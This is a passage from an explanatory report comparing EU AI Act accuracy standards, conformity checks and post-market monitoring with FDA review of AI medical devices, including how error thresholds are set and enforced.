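Technical standards are supposed to fill in some of the detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means an authority has to show that the system breaks the law. Following the standards is voluntary. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including accuracy.

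The draft standard prEN 18229-2 used to cover both accuracy and robustness. Comments on that version closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from Serbia's standards institute. The drafting committee has since moved accuracy to a new part, prEN 18229-4, and robustness to part 5. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the German standards body, lists prEN 18229-4 as a project begun on 4 August 2026. prEN 18229-2 now covers transparency, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July.

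The change is easy to miss because DIN still lists part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", although the summary below it mentions only transparency.

StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the new accuracy part as terminology, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. That part is therefore unlikely to set a limit on wrong answers for a benefits agency, for example. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected the earlier version to cover how to select, measure and validate metrics and what to document, and to leave the difficult choices to providers. Requirements of this kind would still help, since an authority could compare providers' results if, for instance, they all had to report uncertainty in the same way.

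The accuracy standard may not be ready in time. DIN lists September 2025 as the start of its project for part 2 and January 2027 as the draft date, 16 months later. At that pace, the accuracy draft would appear in December 2027, just as the first requirements take effect. The committee could work faster because it can reuse the earlier text. The Commission is also preparing guidelines in case the standards are late, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*.

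Digital Policy Alert reports that a related standard on quality management, EN 18286, became applicable on 14 October 2026. It covers how a provider organises its work and does not specify how accurate the provider's system has to be.

### Who checks the provider

Most providers in the listed fields check their own systems before selling them. Some biometric systems and many medical devices need an assessment by a *notified body*, an organisation that a government has approved to examine products.

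A national authority usually supervises an AI system after it is sold. However, the European Parliament and Council gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. A benefits agency using another company's model would answer to its national authority. Companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides to what extent it will fine public bodies.

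### Real conditions and monitoring

Article 9(7) allows but doesn't require providers to include real-world testing. Article 60 sets the conditions for doing it before release. The provider needs a testing plan approved by the authority, and participants normally have to give informed consent. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once for the same length of time. The provider must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations and decisions.

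A trial of a chatbot that assessed claims would break the last condition if a wrong decision could make a claimant lose her benefit permanently. The agency could avoid this by having staff recheck every refusal and by accepting late appeals from participants.

The 2026 amendments extended Article 60 beyond the listed fields to AI in products such as medical devices. They also allow EU countries to set up similar schemes for products covered by separate safety laws, such as cars and aircraft.

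After a system is sold, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance in real use throughout its life, following a written plan. The Commission was originally going to impose a template for this plan, but it will now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first requirements apply. A voluntary template lets a hospital supplier and a recruitment firm monitor different things, but it also makes their plans harder to compare.

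Article 72 doesn't require a provider to name an error rate at which it will act. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must correct, disable or withdraw it. It must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within ten if the incident may have caused a death. These include grave harm to health or property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A missed appeal deadline might not qualify, so the agency would still need its own threshold for intervening.

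### What the FDA asks of a medical product

In the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA infers this *intended use* largely from what the maker claims in labels and advertising. A general chatbot sold without medical claims normally falls outside the FDA's rules, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The British medical trial used general models of this kind.

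Low-risk wellness products are also outside device regulation. A chatbot that offers to help people relax may need no review, while the same software sold as a treatment for depression would be a device. Some software that advises clinicians is exempt if the clinicians can check the basis of each recommendation themselves, but software that advises patients can't use that exemption.

For products that count as devices, the intended use determines what the maker has to show. A trial of a chatbot that supports adults already seeing a therapist needs different participants and a different comparator from a trial of one that treats people who have no therapist. Many makers of moderate-risk devices choose a *predicate*, a similar device already on the market, and show that theirs is at least as safe and effective. If no suitable predicate exists, the maker has to justify its evidence another way.

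In 2018, for example, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs for diabetic eye disease, after a 900-patient trial with performance goals set in advance. IDx-DR isn't generative, but it gives a result without a specialist checking the image. The goals were 85% for sensitivity (another name for recall) and 82.5% for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. It achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity began at 81.8%, so the system would have failed if the lower end had needed to reach 85%.

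A maker can also ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, and what performance the new version must reach. The maker can then make those changes without a new application. This works well for retraining a mole detector on more images, but it is harder for a chatbot built on another company's model, because the maker may not know how the next version of that model will differ.

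### The FDA's questions about real use

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments, due by 1 December, on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. It asked which metrics and data sources people relied on, how they detected a decline in performance as patients or clinical practice changed, and what should trigger a response. The request created no new duties. It shows that the FDA was still looking for good intervention thresholds after authorising more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices.

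None of those was a generative AI device for mental health. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, whose advice is not binding, met to discuss such devices on 6 November 2025. The FDA asked it to consider a hypothetical language model that provides therapy to an adult with depression on a doctor's prescription, and then variations such as offering it without a prescription or to children. A threshold set for the first product would not be adequate for the others, even if the software were almost identical, because a suicidal teenager using it alone is at much greater risk than an adult whose doctor is following the treatment.

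In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and on software that advises clinicians, leaving more of both outside active regulation. The same month it began taking applications for TEMPO, a pilot for digital devices that treat chronic conditions, including mental health conditions. The FDA may choose not to enforce some requirements, such as authorisation before sale, for selected makers while they collect and share patient data. Patients could get useful products sooner, and the FDA would get the real-world evidence it had asked about. But as with Utah's prescription pilot, some of the evidence of benefit would come after the decision to let people use the product.

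### The two approaches compared

| | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | FDA (devices it reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Must the maker state a threshold in advance? | Yes, under Article 9(8) | No general rule, but trial protocols often include one and change plans must |
| Who chooses it? | The provider | The maker proposes it, and the FDA can reject the evidence as inadequate |
| Is evidence from real use required? | Optional before sale, compulsory afterwards | Depends on the device; the FDA can order studies after sale for some |
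| What triggers action? | A breach of the rules or a serious incident | A death, a serious injury, or a fault that could cause one |
| What does the public see? | Declared accuracy for most stand-alone systems, but not the threshold | Summaries of many decisions, and a database of reported harms |

The EU's rule about thresholds is clearer than the FDA's and will apply in far more fields. But the FDA's check is stronger, because its own reviewers can reject a maker's evidence before the product is sold. Once the EU's rules for regulated products apply in August 2028, an AI medical device sold there will often have to meet a fixed threshold and be checked by an outside assessor.

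In the EU, most providers in the listed fields will have to put their instructions for use, including the declared accuracy, in a public database. A weakness of this approach is that the database won't include the threshold a provider set or its reasons for choosing it. A housing charity could look up that a system was 92% accurate, but not whether the provider had required 91% or 80%. The FDA's summaries sometimes include a trial's goals as well as its results, though the amount of detail varies.

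Neither set of rules would cover the agency's original chatbot, which explains benefit rules and makes no medical claims. The agency could follow NIST's voluntary frameworks, or write binding conditions into its contract with the supplier, as Utah did with Doctronic. A contract could go further than either regulator by specifying the error rate at which the supplier must switch the chatbot off.
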